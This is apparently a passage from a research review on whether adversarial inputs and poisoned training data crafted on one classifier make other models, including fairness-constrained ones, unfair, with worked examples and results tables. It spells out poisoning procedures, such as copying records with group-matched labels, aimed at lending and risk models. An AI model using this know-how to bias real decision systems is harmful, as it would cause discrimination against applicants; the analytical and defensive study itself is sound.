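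The results also varied with the training settings. Delobelle and colleagues tried 30 random combinations of batch size and λ, the weight on hiding the protected attribute. Many runs with λ above 50 did badly on both accuracy and fairness. With that much variation, a difference between two trained networks is weak evidence about what caused it.

Even if every example fooled the network, retraining might not make it fairer, for instance if the errors fell equally on both groups.

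A simple, direct test would be to submit the altered examples to the network before retraining and count the changed decisions in each group. This count would overstate a black-box attacker's success, since this surrogate was trained on the target's own data. The researchers could also retrain a second network on the same number of randomly altered examples to find out whether the attack contributed to the fairness gain.

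Some of the examples might also describe people who could not exist. Unlike a pixel, which can take any brightness, a person's highest qualification can have only one value. If a dataset records it as a series of yes-or-no features, an attack that changes each feature separately can give someone two highest qualifications or none. Delobelle and colleagues did not enforce rules against this, and assumed that small changes would keep the examples valid. A study that counts impossible applicants as successes will overstate the transfer rate that a real attacker could achieve.

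### Three separate questions

The open question from 2020 can be divided according to what the attack is for and what kind of model it meets.

| Question | Aim of the attack | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Does a widened gap transfer? | Widen a gap on the surrogate | Change in the target's gap |
| Does a fairness constraint stop transfer? | Errors or a wider gap | Effect on a constrained target, compared with an unconstrained one |
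| Do transferred errors fall unequally? | Errors | Changed decisions on the target, by group |

An attack that widens the gap between groups can transfer between two models even if neither has a fairness constraint. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) tests this kind of transfer by crafting poisoned data on one classifier and measuring its effect on others.

The question about constraints is closest to the wording used by Delobelle and colleagues, who had an unconstrained surrogate and a constrained network. Answering it requires a control target with the same design and training data but no constraint. Without one, a low transfer rate might only mean that the surrogate was a poor match for that kind of model. Transfer also varies with the random seed, so one pair of targets is not enough. An attacker might not know which constraint the developer used. *Adversarial Attacks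 on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), for example, attacks networks that learn from the links between people, and its attacker optimises one measure of unfairness while the targets are trained to reduce others.

A constrained target should also start with a smaller gap, so comparing how much the gap changes can lead to a different conclusion than comparing its final size. If an attack raises the constrained model's gap from 0.02 to 0.12 and the unconstrained model's from 0.17 to 0.27, the constraint has not weakened the attack, but the constrained model is still fairer.

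Unequal errors need no attacker with an interest in fairness, as the tests by Mao and colleagues on commercial face services suggest.

### Two groups of 100

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups. In each group, 50 people would repay, and the target approves exactly those 50, so both gaps are zero. An attacker can alter every application, and each attempt to reverse a decision has a 40% chance of working on the target.

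An error-directed attack tries to reverse all 200 decisions. In each group, 20 approvals become rejections and 20 rejections become approvals, so each group still has 50 approvals. The target now gets 80 decisions wrong, but the demographic parity gap is still zero. The equal opportunity gap is also still zero, because 30 of the 50 people who would repay are approved in each group.

A fairness-directed attack instead tries to reverse only the unprivileged group's approvals and the privileged group's rejections. This leaves 30 approved in the unprivileged group and 70 in the privileged group. The demographic parity gap is 0.40 and the disparate impact ratio is 30/70, or 0.43. The attack changes 40 decisions, half as many as the error-directed attack.

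With a transfer rate of t, the unprivileged group keeps 50(1 − t) approvals and the privileged group has 50(1 + t), so

disparate impact ratio = (1 − t) / (1 + t)

The ratio falls below 0.8 once t exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. A transfer rate too low to reliably get a particular application approved can therefore be enough to break the four-fifths rule. If the lender approves a share p of each group instead of half, the threshold becomes p/(4 + p). When only 10% of applicants are approved, the threshold is about 2.4%, because a few extra approvals in the privileged group are a large proportional increase.

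The share of applications an attacker can alter matters as much as the transfer rate. If the transfer rate is t, an attacker who can alter only a share c of the applications in each group has the same effect as one who can alter all of them at a transfer rate of ct. At a 40% transfer rate, the attacker would need to alter about 28% of the relevant applications to break the rule. An individual applicant could not do that, but a broker who submits applications for many people might.

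The four-fifths rule, as used in employment, is less mechanical than its formula. Under the guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), smaller differences can also count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, while larger ones may not count if they rest on small numbers. For example, if 44 of 100 people in one group and 56 of 100 in another are approved, the ratio is 0.79, but the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. The rule may also be withdrawn. The US Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

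The example assumes that attacks work equally well in both groups and in both directions. If they don't, an error-directed attack can damage fairness as much as one designed to do so. Suppose the attack reverses 60% of approvals and 20% of rejections in the unprivileged group, but 20% of approvals and 60% of rejections in the privileged group. The overall transfer rate is still 40% in each group. But the unprivileged group now has 20 + 10 = 30 approvals and the privileged group has 40 + 30 = 70, the same as under the fairness-directed attack. The transfer rate for each group would not reveal this, so researchers also need to report which way the decisions changed.

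### The gradient argument applied to a gap

The formula from Demontis and colleagues explains when a transferred attack raises the target's loss. A similar argument works for a gap, once the gap is written as something that changes smoothly. The share of people approved does not, since it jumps whenever someone crosses the threshold and is otherwise flat. The average score is smooth. If s(x) is the score that the target gives to applicant x, with higher scores favouring approval, the gap in group mean scores is

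Γ = (average of s(x) in the privileged group) − (average of s(x) in the unprivileged group)

A fairness-directed attacker tries to increase Γ, by raising scores in the privileged group and lowering them in the unprivileged one. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the target's score for person i and ĝᵢ the gradient of the surrogate's. If each person's features may change by a Euclidean length of at most ε, the best changes according to the surrogate are

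δ̂ᵢ = + ε · ĝᵢ / ‖ĝᵢ‖ in the privileged group

δ̂ᵢ = − ε · ĝᵢ / ‖ĝᵢ‖ in the unprivileged group

For small changes, person i's score on the target moves by about ε‖gᵢ‖Rᵢ in the intended direction, where Rᵢ is the cosine between gᵢ and ĝᵢ. With two classes, this is the same gradient alignment as before, because for a given label the loss gradient is just the score gradient multiplied by a number of the same sign in both models. Averaging over each group gives

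ΔΓ ≈ ε · (M₀ + M₁)

where M₀ is the average of ‖gᵢ‖Rᵢ in the privileged group and M₁ the average in the unprivileged group. A white-box attack has Rᵢ = 1 for everyone.

Gradient size and alignment therefore matter within each group, and an average over the whole population can be misleading. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the target's gradients have length 1 in the privileged group and 3 in the unprivileged group. A white-box attack would widen the gap by 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.40. A surrogate with an alignment of 0.5 in the privileged group and 0.1 in the unprivileged group would widen it by 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.08. A second surrogate, with alignments of 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, would widen it by 0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.16. If the groups are the same size, both surrogates have an average alignment of 0.3, but the second widens the gap twice as much because it is better aligned with the target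 in the unprivileged group, where the target's gradients are larger.

For an error-directed attack, the groups' contributions are subtracted instead of added. The equal opportunity gap compares people in each group who deserve approval. The attack lowers all their scores, so the gap between the groups' mean scores changes by about ε · (M₁ − M₀), where M₁ and M₀ are averaged over these people only. If the groups are equally sensitive and equally well aligned, the gap doesn't change. With the numbers above, the first surrogate would reduce the gap by 0.02 and the second would increase it by 0.14, so an attack meant only to cause errors can either narrow or widen the gap.

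A fairness constraint may reduce Γ without making it harder to change. In a linear model with weights w, Γ equals w · d, where d is the difference between the two groups' average features. A constraint that sets Γ to zero makes w perpendicular to d. But the model's gradient is still w for everyone, so a white-box attack can widen the gap by 2ε‖w‖.

The constraint can, however, turn the target's gradient away from that of an unconstrained surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's weights are (3, 4) and the groups differ only in the first feature. If the constrained target ignores that feature and keeps the other weight, its weights are (0, 4). The alignment is 16/(5 × 4) = 0.8, so the transferred attack achieves 80% of the white-box effect. If the surrogate's weights are (12, 5) and the target's are (0, 5), the alignment is only 0.38. In this simple case, transfer suffers most when the unconstrained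 model relied heavily on the feature the constraint removed. An attacker who trained the surrogate under the same constraint would recover the full effect. The example is simpler than real training, where a model that can no longer use one feature will usually shift weight to others correlated with it.

The same change in mean scores can change many decisions or none. Suppose the approval threshold is 0.5, and an attack raises every score in the privileged group by 0.1 and lowers every score in the unprivileged group by 0.1, so Γ rises by 0.2. If all the original scores were 0.2 or 0.8, no decision changes. If they were all 0.45 or 0.55, the target now approves everyone in the privileged group and nobody in the unprivileged group. A constraint that adjusts the thresholds after training can therefore change how many decisions an attack of a given size changes, by changing how many people are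 close to a threshold.

For poisoning, the gap Γ on clean data replaces the validation loss, and the relevant gradients describe how each model's gap changes when a poisoned point moves. A constraint in training affects these gradients directly, because it is part of the objective that the target minimises on the poisoned data. The same poisoned point can therefore shift a constrained and an unconstrained model in different directions, even if the two models made similar decisions before the attack.

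## Can training data poisoned on one model make another model unfair?

Training data poisoned on one model can make another model unfair, at least when the two models are similar. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo optimised poisoned records on a logistic regression model. The same records also widened the gap between groups in support vector machines and a naive Bayes classifier, but had a much weaker effect on decision trees and random forests. Later researchers developed stronger attacks, but didn't test whether records crafted on one kind of model would work on another.

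A poisoning attacker needs a way to influence the training data. Solans and colleagues mention a developer who selects records to bias a tool that predicts reoffending, and malicious respondents to an online survey whose answers later become training data. The attacker might also want the unfairness to be noticed. Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggest that someone could make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit the agency.

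### A loss that rewards unequal treatment

The attack by Solans and colleagues is one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is the developer's ordinary training, which finds the parameters w* that best fit the training data, including the poisoned record x_c. The outer problem belongs to the attacker, who moves x_c so that the resulting model treats the groups as unequally as possible:

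maximise L(w*) over x_c, where w* minimises 𝓛 on the training data plus (x_c, y_c)

The attacker calculates L on clean validation data. The poisoned record's label y_c stays fixed during the search, and each of its features must stay within the range found in the training data. The researchers kept this limit loose to learn how much damage a barely restricted attacker could do.

Since the disparate impact ratio has no useful gradient, Solans and colleagues replace it with a smooth loss:

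L = Σ ℓ(+1, x_k, w*) over the unprivileged group + (p/m) · Σ ℓ(−1, x_j, w*) over the privileged group

Here p and m are the numbers of people in the unprivileged and privileged groups, and the factor p/m gives the groups equal weight. The formula assigns every unprivileged person the favourable label (+1) and every privileged person the unfavourable one (−1), regardless of their true labels. A model that does badly on these assigned labels rejects unprivileged people and approves privileged ones, which is what the attacker wants.

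This loss is closely related to Γ, the gap in group mean scores. If ℓ were −1 times the label times the score, L would equal p · Γ. The usual loss for logistic regression is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is the label and s is the score, and it grows faster for people whom the model already treats badly. If an unprivileged person's score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, an approval becomes a rejection and the loss rises by 0.50. If another unprivileged person's score falls from −2 to −3, the loss rises by 0.92, although the model had already rejected that person. The attack can therefore raise the loss without changing the disparate impact ratio. In a two-dimensional example, though, Solans and colleagues found that raising L did lower the ratio.

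Solans and colleagues raise L using the same poisoning gradient as Demontis and colleagues, but replace the ordinary loss with the group-weighted loss. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and training sets w to the average of ten numbers, nine clean and one poisoned. Moving the poisoned number by 1 moves w by 0.1. If L rises by 5 for each unit of w, the poisoning gradient is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. With many parameters, the matrices in the formula do the same calculation for all of them at once. Support vector machines with curved boundaries need an extra term, because a poisoned record can become one of the examples the model compares new inputs to, and then it affects the score directly.

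The search proceeds as follows.

1. Pick a real record at random and flip its label. A record that the model already classifies correctly has almost no influence on training, so the gradient there would be close to zero and the search would never start.
2. Move the record a small step along the poisoning gradient, and bring any feature that has left the permitted range back to the edge.
3. Retrain the model and repeat until L stops improving.

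An attacker can create many poisoned records by inserting them all and then adjusting each in turn, or by adding and optimising them one at a time. The second method is faster but less effective, because each new record changes the model that the earlier ones were optimised for.

### From logistic regression to other models

Solans and colleagues first tested the attack on synthetic datasets of 2,000 people, each described by two features and a protected attribute that the attack did not alter. They varied the separation between the groups across ten levels, from 0 to 9, and ran each attack ten times per level. In the white-box tests, the attacker optimised the records on the target, a logistic regression model. In the black-box tests, the target was a linear support vector machine, which the attacker did not query, and the surrogate was a logistic regression model trained on separately generated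 data.

Both attacks made the models less fair at every level of separation between the groups, and more so when the groups were further apart to begin with. The effect on accuracy was moderate. The poisoned models wrongly approved more privileged people, as intended, but unexpectedly they also wrongly rejected fewer unprivileged people. Solans and colleagues attribute this to the attack being designed to preserve accuracy. However, their loss has no term for accuracy, so the poisoned models may just have approved more people in both groups, with the largest increase in the privileged group.

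On the COMPAS dataset, with 6,167 people and 18 features, poisoning raised wrongful rejections in the unprivileged group and wrongful approvals in the privileged group, as intended. The white-box attack grew steadily stronger with more poisoned records. The black-box attack did too, up to about 20% poisoned data, and then became erratic. Beyond that point it sometimes made the model more unfair, but it also cut accuracy sharply enough for a developer to notice.

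For comparison, they also tested logistic regression with a poisoning attack by Demontis and colleagues that aims to increase the model's error. It affected fairness far less than the attacks designed to do so. Mehrabi and colleagues later also found that a different attack aimed at error was very good at reducing accuracy but poor at widening the fairness gap.

In a test on COMPAS, poisoned records optimised on logistic regression made five other types of model less fair, with results averaged over five runs. The effect was clear for linear and nonlinear support vector machines and for Gaussian naive Bayes, which describes each feature with a bell curve. It was more limited for a decision tree and a random forest.

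This is almost the reverse of the result for altered inputs, which fooled random forests very easily in the experiments on handwritten digits. The reason may be that a small change to an input can push it across one of a tree's thresholds, whereas a poisoned record has to change where training puts those thresholds. A tree can also isolate unusual records in a small branch, where they affect few other people. In a linear model, every record affects the same weights, which apply to everyone. The result agrees with the finding by Demontis and colleagues that a poisoning surrogate has to respond to new training data much as the target does.

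None of these targets had a fairness constraint, so the study answers only the first of the three questions about fairness transfer, whether a widened gap can carry over from one ordinary model to another. The attacker's surrogate dataset also came from the same population as the target's. Solans and colleagues published their results as graphs without a table of values, so it is hard to say what fraction of the white-box effect transferred.

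### Two poisoned records, copied many times

Mehrabi and colleagues developed two attacks that start from one record in each group and make many copies of it. They tested both on German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset on drug use, where the model predicts whether someone has ever taken cocaine. The protected attribute was gender.

The influence attack maximises a loss with two parts:

L = (loss for errors) + λ · (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · d(xᵢ)

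In the second part, zᵢ is 1 for a person in the privileged group and 0 otherwise, z̄ is the average of zᵢ, and d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the favourable side. The sum divided by N is the covariance between group membership and distance. If a share q of the population is privileged, this covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the two groups' average distances, or a quarter of that difference when the groups are the same size. It is therefore another smooth measure of the gap between groups. The attacker uses λ to set how much the attack should damage fairness rather than accuracy. When λ is small, the attack is close to an ordinary one that aims to increase the model's errors.

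The attack repeatedly trains the model, moves the two poisoned records to increase L, and updates all the copies. Mehrabi and colleagues assume the developer uses an anomaly detector to discard records that lie too far from the rest of their class. After each move, the attacker therefore shifts the poisoned records back to the nearest point the detector accepts.

The anchoring attack needs neither gradients nor a surrogate model. The attacker finds a privileged person with an unfavourable label and adds copies of that person with a favourable label, then finds an unprivileged person with a favourable label and adds copies with an unfavourable one. A model trained on these data should give similar people the new labels. The attacker picks the two people by chance in the random version, and in the non-random version picks those who resemble the most other people in the data, so that each copy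 might influence more decisions.

The influence attack widened the gap most. It also beat the group-weighted loss from Solans and colleagues, and the anchoring attack beat that loss in most cases. But Mehrabi and colleagues ran the group-weighted loss in their own procedure, with two starting records and many copies, so they compared the losses, not the full attacks.

These experiments did not test transfer. The influence attack optimised its poisoned records on the model it was attacking, and Mehrabi and colleagues report no results for those records on any other model. The attacker also computed L on the test data later used to measure the damage, which a real attacker would rarely have.

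Attempts to reproduce the study had mixed results. Two teams published reports called *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022) confirmed most of the original claims and published corrections for the rest. They found that both attacks made models less fair and outperformed earlier attacks, and that λ controlled the effect on accuracy. They also reversed the sign of λ, so that the attack added records that reduced an existing gap. Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce the results from the paper alone and had difficulty even with the original code. After rewriting parts of the code and making many assumptions, they supported three of the five main claims. They also found that changing the attack's stopping rule changed how well it worked. A third team, Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022), published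 a report whose title begins with "[¬Re]", the journal's mark for an unsuccessful reproduction. The claim that the attacks can widen a gap is therefore fairly well supported, but it is unclear exactly how strong they are.

### Making group membership predict the label

*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) describes a more recent method, the Proportional Fairness Attack, which doesn't need gradients and so also works on decision trees. The most unfair model possible predicts the favourable outcome for everyone in the privileged group and no one in the unprivileged group, which makes the demographic parity gap 1. The attack therefore gives every poisoned record the label that this model would predict.

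The attacker chooses the other features of these records with the help of a surrogate.

1. Train the surrogate on the clean data plus the poisoned records created so far.
2. Find the people in the clean data for whom the surrogate does not yet predict Ŷ = S. These are privileged people it would reject and unprivileged people it would approve.
3. Choose one of the two groups, copy some of these people from it, and give the copies a label equal to their group. If there is nobody left to copy, make up records with random features.
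4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The attacker builds 100 candidate datasets this way, calculates the percentage change in unfairness and in accuracy that each one causes on held-out data, and picks the dataset with the best combination. A loss of accuracy counts extra against a candidate, since a developer might not deploy a model that is noticeably less accurate.

The rule for choosing a group in step 3 has a problem. Chan and Tong define a margin for each group,

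M_s = P(Y = 1, S = s) − P(Y = 0, S = s)

and tell the attacker to add records to whichever group would make |M₁ − M₀| larger. On COMPAS, the privileged group has about 339 more favourable than unfavourable labels, and the unprivileged group about 244 more. Adding 100 poisoned records to the privileged group changes the difference from 339 − 244 = 95 to 439 − 244 = 195. Adding 100 to the unprivileged group changes it to 339 − 144 = 195. The total number of records is the same in both cases, so the rule always ends in a tie, whatever the data. The code may calculate the margins differently, for example from the surrogate's new predictions, but the published formula can't be what makes the attack effective.

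### Why the attack works on naive Bayes

Chan and Tong prove that enough poisoned records of this kind will make a naive Bayes classifier predict Ŷ = S for everyone. Naive Bayes scores each label y by multiplying how common the label is, how common the person's group is among people with that label, and how common each of their other features is among them:

score(y) = P(Y = y) · P(S = s | Y = y) · P(X₁ = x₁ | Y = y) · P(X₂ = x₂ | Y = y) · …

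The model then picks the label with the higher score. The proof shows that as the attacker adds records, the score for the label that matches the person's group, divided by the score for the other label, grows without limit. The added records make the two labels equally common, so the factor for how common each label is cancels out. Each poisoned record also makes the person's group more common among people with the matching label and relatively rarer among the others, so the ratio for the group factor tends to infinity. The ratios for the features tend to 1, because the poisoned records have random features that eventually swamp any connection between the features and the label.

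Suppose, for example, that a lender has records of 100 people in each group, with favourable labels for 60 in the privileged group and 40 in the unprivileged group. Of the people with favourable labels, 80% own a home, compared with 20% of the others. For a privileged applicant without a home, the odds of approval based on group membership alone are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Not owning a home multiplies those odds by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which gives 0.375. This is below 1, so the model rejects the applicant.

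The attacker now adds 100 privileged people with favourable labels and 100 unprivileged people with unfavourable labels. Half of each set own a home. The ratio for group membership rises to 160/40 = 4. Now 70 of the 200 people with favourable labels have no home, compared with 130 of the 200 with unfavourable labels, so the ratio for having no home rises from 0.25 to 0.54. The product is 2.15, and the model approves the applicant. By the same arithmetic, it now rejects an unprivileged applicant who owns a home, whom it would have approved before.

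But the guarantee holds only if the attacker has an unlimited budget. In the example, the attacker has already doubled the number of records in the lender's data. If the model used three features like home ownership and all three counted against a privileged applicant, the product would be 4 × 0.54³, or about 0.62, and the model would still reject them. In practice, Chan and Tong found that copying real people, as in step 2, widened the gap much more than using random features.

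### Results on four kinds of model

Chan and Tong tested the attack on the same three datasets as Mehrabi and colleagues, again with gender as the protected attribute. They targeted Gaussian naive Bayes, logistic regression, a decision tree and k-nearest neighbours, which gives each person the most common label among the most similar training records. They also ran the two anchoring attacks. In the main comparison, the attacker added one poisoned record for every clean one.

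The table shows the average change over the three datasets. Its random anchoring results are for the version of the attack that picks the most unfair of 100 candidate datasets.

| Target | Gap, random anchoring | Accuracy, random anchoring | Gap, Proportional Fairness Attack | Accuracy, Proportional Fairness Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | +0.22 | −8 points | +0.61 | −41 points |
| Logistic regression | +0.46 | −11 points | +0.78 | −25 points |
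| Decision tree | −0.02 | −8 points | +0.66 | −24 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.00 | −5 points | +0.31 | −16 points |

The gap here is the demographic parity gap. Chan and Tong also measured the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps in approval rates between groups, one among people whose true label is favourable and the other among people whose true label is unfavourable. It reached its maximum of 1 in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, but never under the anchoring attacks.

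The anchoring attack fails on the decision tree and nearest neighbours, probably because all its records are copies of just two people. A tree can put each set of copies in its own branch, and the copies affect nearest-neighbour predictions only for people similar to those two. The Proportional Fairness Attack spreads its records over many different people. On COMPAS, a person's label matches their gender group in about 51% of the clean records and, by design, in all the poisoned ones. Gender alone therefore predicts about 75% of the labels in the combined data, a pattern strong enough for almost any learning method to find.

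This is a reason to expect the attack to transfer between types of model, but Chan and Tong left testing that to future work. Their table shows that the attack can work on four kinds of model when the surrogate matches the target. The attacker also had the target's training data, and the targets received gender as an input, which gave them a direct way to learn the poisoned pattern. A lender's model that is not given an applicant's gender could learn the pattern only through other features correlated with gender, and the effect might be much smaller.

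The attack is meant to leave performance intact, so the accuracy losses make it much easier to notice than intended. They are also puzzling. A model that decided purely by gender would still be right about 51% of the time on COMPAS. The unconstrained network that Delobelle and colleagues trained on that dataset was 71.5% accurate, so making a similar model decide purely by gender should lower its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Chan and Tong report a loss of 41.9 for naive Bayes. Either their clean model was unusually accurate, or the figure isn't a plain difference in accuracy.

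In the German Credit results, as in the study by Delobelle and colleagues, Y = 1 probably means bad credit, since only 30% of people in the training data have that label. If so, the group that Chan and Tong treat as privileged has more bad risks, and the attack harmed that group, rather than the unprivileged one, by making the model reject it. The size of the gap is the same either way.

### How strong is the evidence for transfer?

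The attacks differ most in how much the attacker knew about the target.

| Attack | Crafted on | Tested on | Poisoned data | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-weighted loss | Logistic regression with separate data | Six types of model | Various shares, erratic above about 20% | Clearly wider, but only slightly for trees and forests |
| Influence attack | The target itself | The same model | Up to one record per clean record | Wider than with the group-weighted loss |
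| Random anchoring | No model | Four types of model | One record per clean record | From 0.02 narrower to 0.46 wider |
| Proportional Fairness Attack | Same type of model as the target | Four types of model | One record per clean record | Wider by 0.31 to 0.78 |

Only the experiments with the group-weighted loss used a surrogate that differed from the target in both training data and model type. The anchoring results are also relevant because that attack isn't fitted to any model, so it can't depend on the quirks of a surrogate. But choosing the most unfair of 100 candidates requires some way to predict how the target will respond, and an attacker who had to submit one dataset blindly would do worse on average. In both sets of experiments, the attack worked on logistic regression and naive Bayes but had little effect on decision trees.

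The threat depends partly on how much of the training data an attacker can poison. Someone who fills in a public survey is unlikely to supply a fifth of the records, let alone half. A dishonest data supplier or developer could, but they would often know what type of model the data were for and so have less need for an attack that transfers between models.

In a master's thesis, *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ruiz Guinazu (2026) tried a gradient-based attack and a label-flipping attack on five datasets. Neither had a statistically significant effect on logistic regression without a fairness constraint, and Ruiz Guinazu concludes that the constraint itself creates the vulnerability. This conflicts with the results from Solans and colleagues, who reported averages over a few runs and no significance tests. It is harder to reconcile with the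 results from Chan and Tong, where the gap for logistic regression grew by at least 0.77 on every dataset. Ordinary logistic regression can clearly become unfair when the attacker controls half the training data, so the disagreement is probably about the effect of smaller amounts of poison.

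## Does a fairness constraint protect a model from poisoned data?

A fairness constraint does not reliably protect a model from poisoned data and can make the damage worse. Solans and colleagues transferred poisoned records only between models without a fairness constraint. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used an unconstrained model to help choose poisoned records and found that these records harmed constrained target models more than an unconstrained one.

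### Scoring records by loss and fairness gap

The attacker in this study mainly wants to raise the target's error rate. The attacker has the clean training data and knows the type of model, the training settings and the constraint, but can't make up records. In adversarial sampling, the attacker adds real records from a separate pool; adversarial labelling also lets the attacker flip the labels on those records. Someone who decides which past cases enter a dataset could carry out adversarial sampling without falsifying anything.

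The constraint limits the equalised odds gap, Δ, which is the larger of the gap among people with favourable true labels and the gap among people with unfavourable ones. Among models with Δ at most δ, the developer looks for the one with the lowest training loss. But the developer can measure Δ only on the training data, which include the poisoned records.

Finding the most damaging set of records exactly is intractable, so Chang and colleagues add them one at a time. If there are n clean records and the attacker may add k, each candidate (x, y) in the pool gets the score

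(k/n) · ℓ(y, x, w) + λ · Δ(w, clean data plus k copies of (x, y))

The first term favours records that the current model, with parameters w, gets badly wrong. The second favours records that would produce a wide gap if copies of them filled the attacker's whole budget. The attacker uses these copies only for scoring, then adds the one record with the highest score, updates w and scores the pool again.

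The study's two algorithms differ in how they update w. Algorithm 1 lowers the training loss plus a penalty on the gap, so w roughly follows the constrained target. It needs a smooth approximation of the gap, so the attacker used a support vector machine, although the targets were logistic regression models. Algorithm 2 lowers only the loss, so w is an unconstrained surrogate for the constrained target. The attacker still has to know the fairness measure to calculate the score, unless λ is zero, in which case the method reduces to an earlier attack on ordinary models that does not account for fairness.

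Chang and colleagues prove that Algorithm 1's shortfall from the best possible attack shrinks in proportion to 1/√k if the loss and the gap are both convex functions of the parameters. The real gap isn't convex, so the proof applies only to a convex approximation of it.

### How a few records gain influence

Suppose a lender's data include 650 people who repaid their loans, 600 from the larger group and 50 from the smaller. A model approves 576 of the 600 and 48 of the 50, which is 96% of each group. The attacker adds 50 people from the smaller group who repaid but whose features resemble those of defaulters, so the model rejects them all. The smaller group's approval rate falls to 48 out of 100, and the gap between the groups in the training data becomes 0.48. Adding the same 50 records to the larger group would have lowered its rate only to 576 out of 650, or 89%, for a gap of 0.07.

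An unconstrained model can get the 50 added records wrong, since they are a small part of the data. A constrained model has to close the gap in the training data. It could approve the unusual applicants, but then it would also approve similar people who will default. Or it could reject another 288 good applicants in the larger group, bringing that group's rate down to 48% too. That would close the gap in the training data, but among new applicants the model would approve about 96% of the good ones in the smaller group and 48% in the larger group. The constraint would have lowered accuracy and created a gap of 48 percentage points that did not exist before the attack.

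The COMPAS experiments by Chang and colleagues fit this pattern. Only 7.2% of their 2,111 clean training records, or about 152 people, belonged to the smallest combination of group and label. An attacker who added one record for every ten clean ones added 211, and Algorithm 2 put most of them in that combination when its score included the fairness gap. Models constrained with δ = 0.01 classified about 20% of the poisoned records correctly, and almost 40% when the attacker added twice as many. Unconstrained models got nearly all of them wrong, which suggests that the poisoned records had little effect on their training. The larger group lost more accuracy in the constrained models, while the smaller group lost more in the unconstrained model.

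### The same poison with and without a constraint

The table shows accuracy and the equalised odds gap on clean COMPAS test data, averaged over 100 runs, after adversarial sampling with one poisoned record for every ten clean ones. For δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the developer enforced the constraint during training by solving a series of weighted classification problems. For δ = 0, the developer trained an ordinary model and then randomly changed some of its decisions, with probabilities that depended on the person's group and the original decision.

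| Source of the poisoned records | No constraint | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | 93.7%, gap 0.21 | 94.0%, gap 0.11 | 93.5%, gap 0.06 | 87.4%, gap 0.07 |
| Algorithm 2, loss only | 87.6%, gap 0.26 | 81.5%, gap 0.19 | 78.0%, gap 0.30 | 70.8%, gap 0.27 |
| Algorithm 2, loss and gap | Not reported | 80.6%, gap 0.29 | 73.1%, gap 0.37 | 71.6%, gap 0.53 |
| Algorithm 1, loss and gap | Not reported | 81.2%, gap 0.12 | 77.6%, gap 0.21 | 73.9%, gap 0.25 |

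The loss-only attack is a direct test of whether a constraint stops transfer, because the attacker ignored fairness and used an unconstrained surrogate against both constrained and unconstrained targets. The unconstrained target lost 6.1 percentage points of accuracy, while the constrained ones lost between 12.5 and 16.6. Under the two stricter constraints, the fairness gap also grew by 0.20 or more, compared with 0.05 without a constraint, and ended up slightly wider than the unconstrained model's. Under the loosest constraint, the target remained fairer than the unconstrained one, with a gap of 0.19 compared with 0.26.

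This test isolates the effect of the constraint well, but it gave the attacker two advantages that an outside attacker would usually lack. The surrogate was a logistic regression model like the targets, and the attacker had the targets' clean training data.

On COMPAS, Algorithm 1 widened the gap less than Algorithm 2 did, even though its surrogate is designed to be closer to the constrained target. This suggests that an attacker gains little by training the surrogate under the target's constraint, but the evidence is weak because Algorithm 1 used a different type of model and an approximate gap. On the Adult dataset, Algorithm 1 sometimes did better. With adversarial labelling, it raised the gap of the δ = 0 target from 0.03 to 0.34, while the version of Algorithm 2 that includes the gap in its score raised it to 0.09.

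The way Chang and colleagues prepared the data probably exaggerates the damage. They removed the 40% of COMPAS records that a preliminary model found hardest to classify and put them in the attacker's pool. Logistic regression is only 66.6% accurate on the full dataset, so this split made the clean models unusually accurate and gave the attacker an unusual supply of misleading records. Still, the choice of records from the pool mattered, since records picked at random lowered the δ = 0.01 target's accuracy by only 4.3 points, compared with 15.5 for the loss-only attack.

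On Adult, crude tampering sometimes harmed fairness about as much as the best crafted attack. Flipping the labels of randomly chosen records raised the gap of the δ = 0.01 target from 0.04 to 0.24, while the unconstrained model's gap barely moved. Random flips require no surrogate and resemble ordinary labelling mistakes, so a strict constraint may amplify the effect of those mistakes too.

### Attacking two fairness methods with the same records

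An attacker may know which gap the developer wants to limit but not which method the developer uses to limit it. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (Van, Du and colleagues, 2021) tested each set of poisoned records on both methods in the table above, this time applied to support vector machines. The attacker knew the model's structure and the fairness measure, and used a surrogate trained with a simple penalty on the gap.

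They score a candidate by

α · loss + (1 − α) · γ · Δ(clean data plus the poison so far plus the candidate)

where γ puts the two terms on the same scale. With α = 1 the attack aims only at accuracy, and with α = 0 only at fairness. The second term measures the gap after adding one more record, whereas Chang and colleagues imagine a whole budget of copies. Van and colleagues also added a third kind of attack, in which the attacker flips one yes-or-no feature in each record of the pool before choosing among them.

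This feature attack with α = 0 had the following effects on COMPAS, again with one poisoned record for every ten clean ones. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Fairness measure | Method | Gap, clean | Gap, poisoned | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | In training, δ = 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.207 | 94.8% | 89.7% |
| Equalised odds | After training, δ = 0 | 0.095 | 0.198 | 87.7% | 76.4% |
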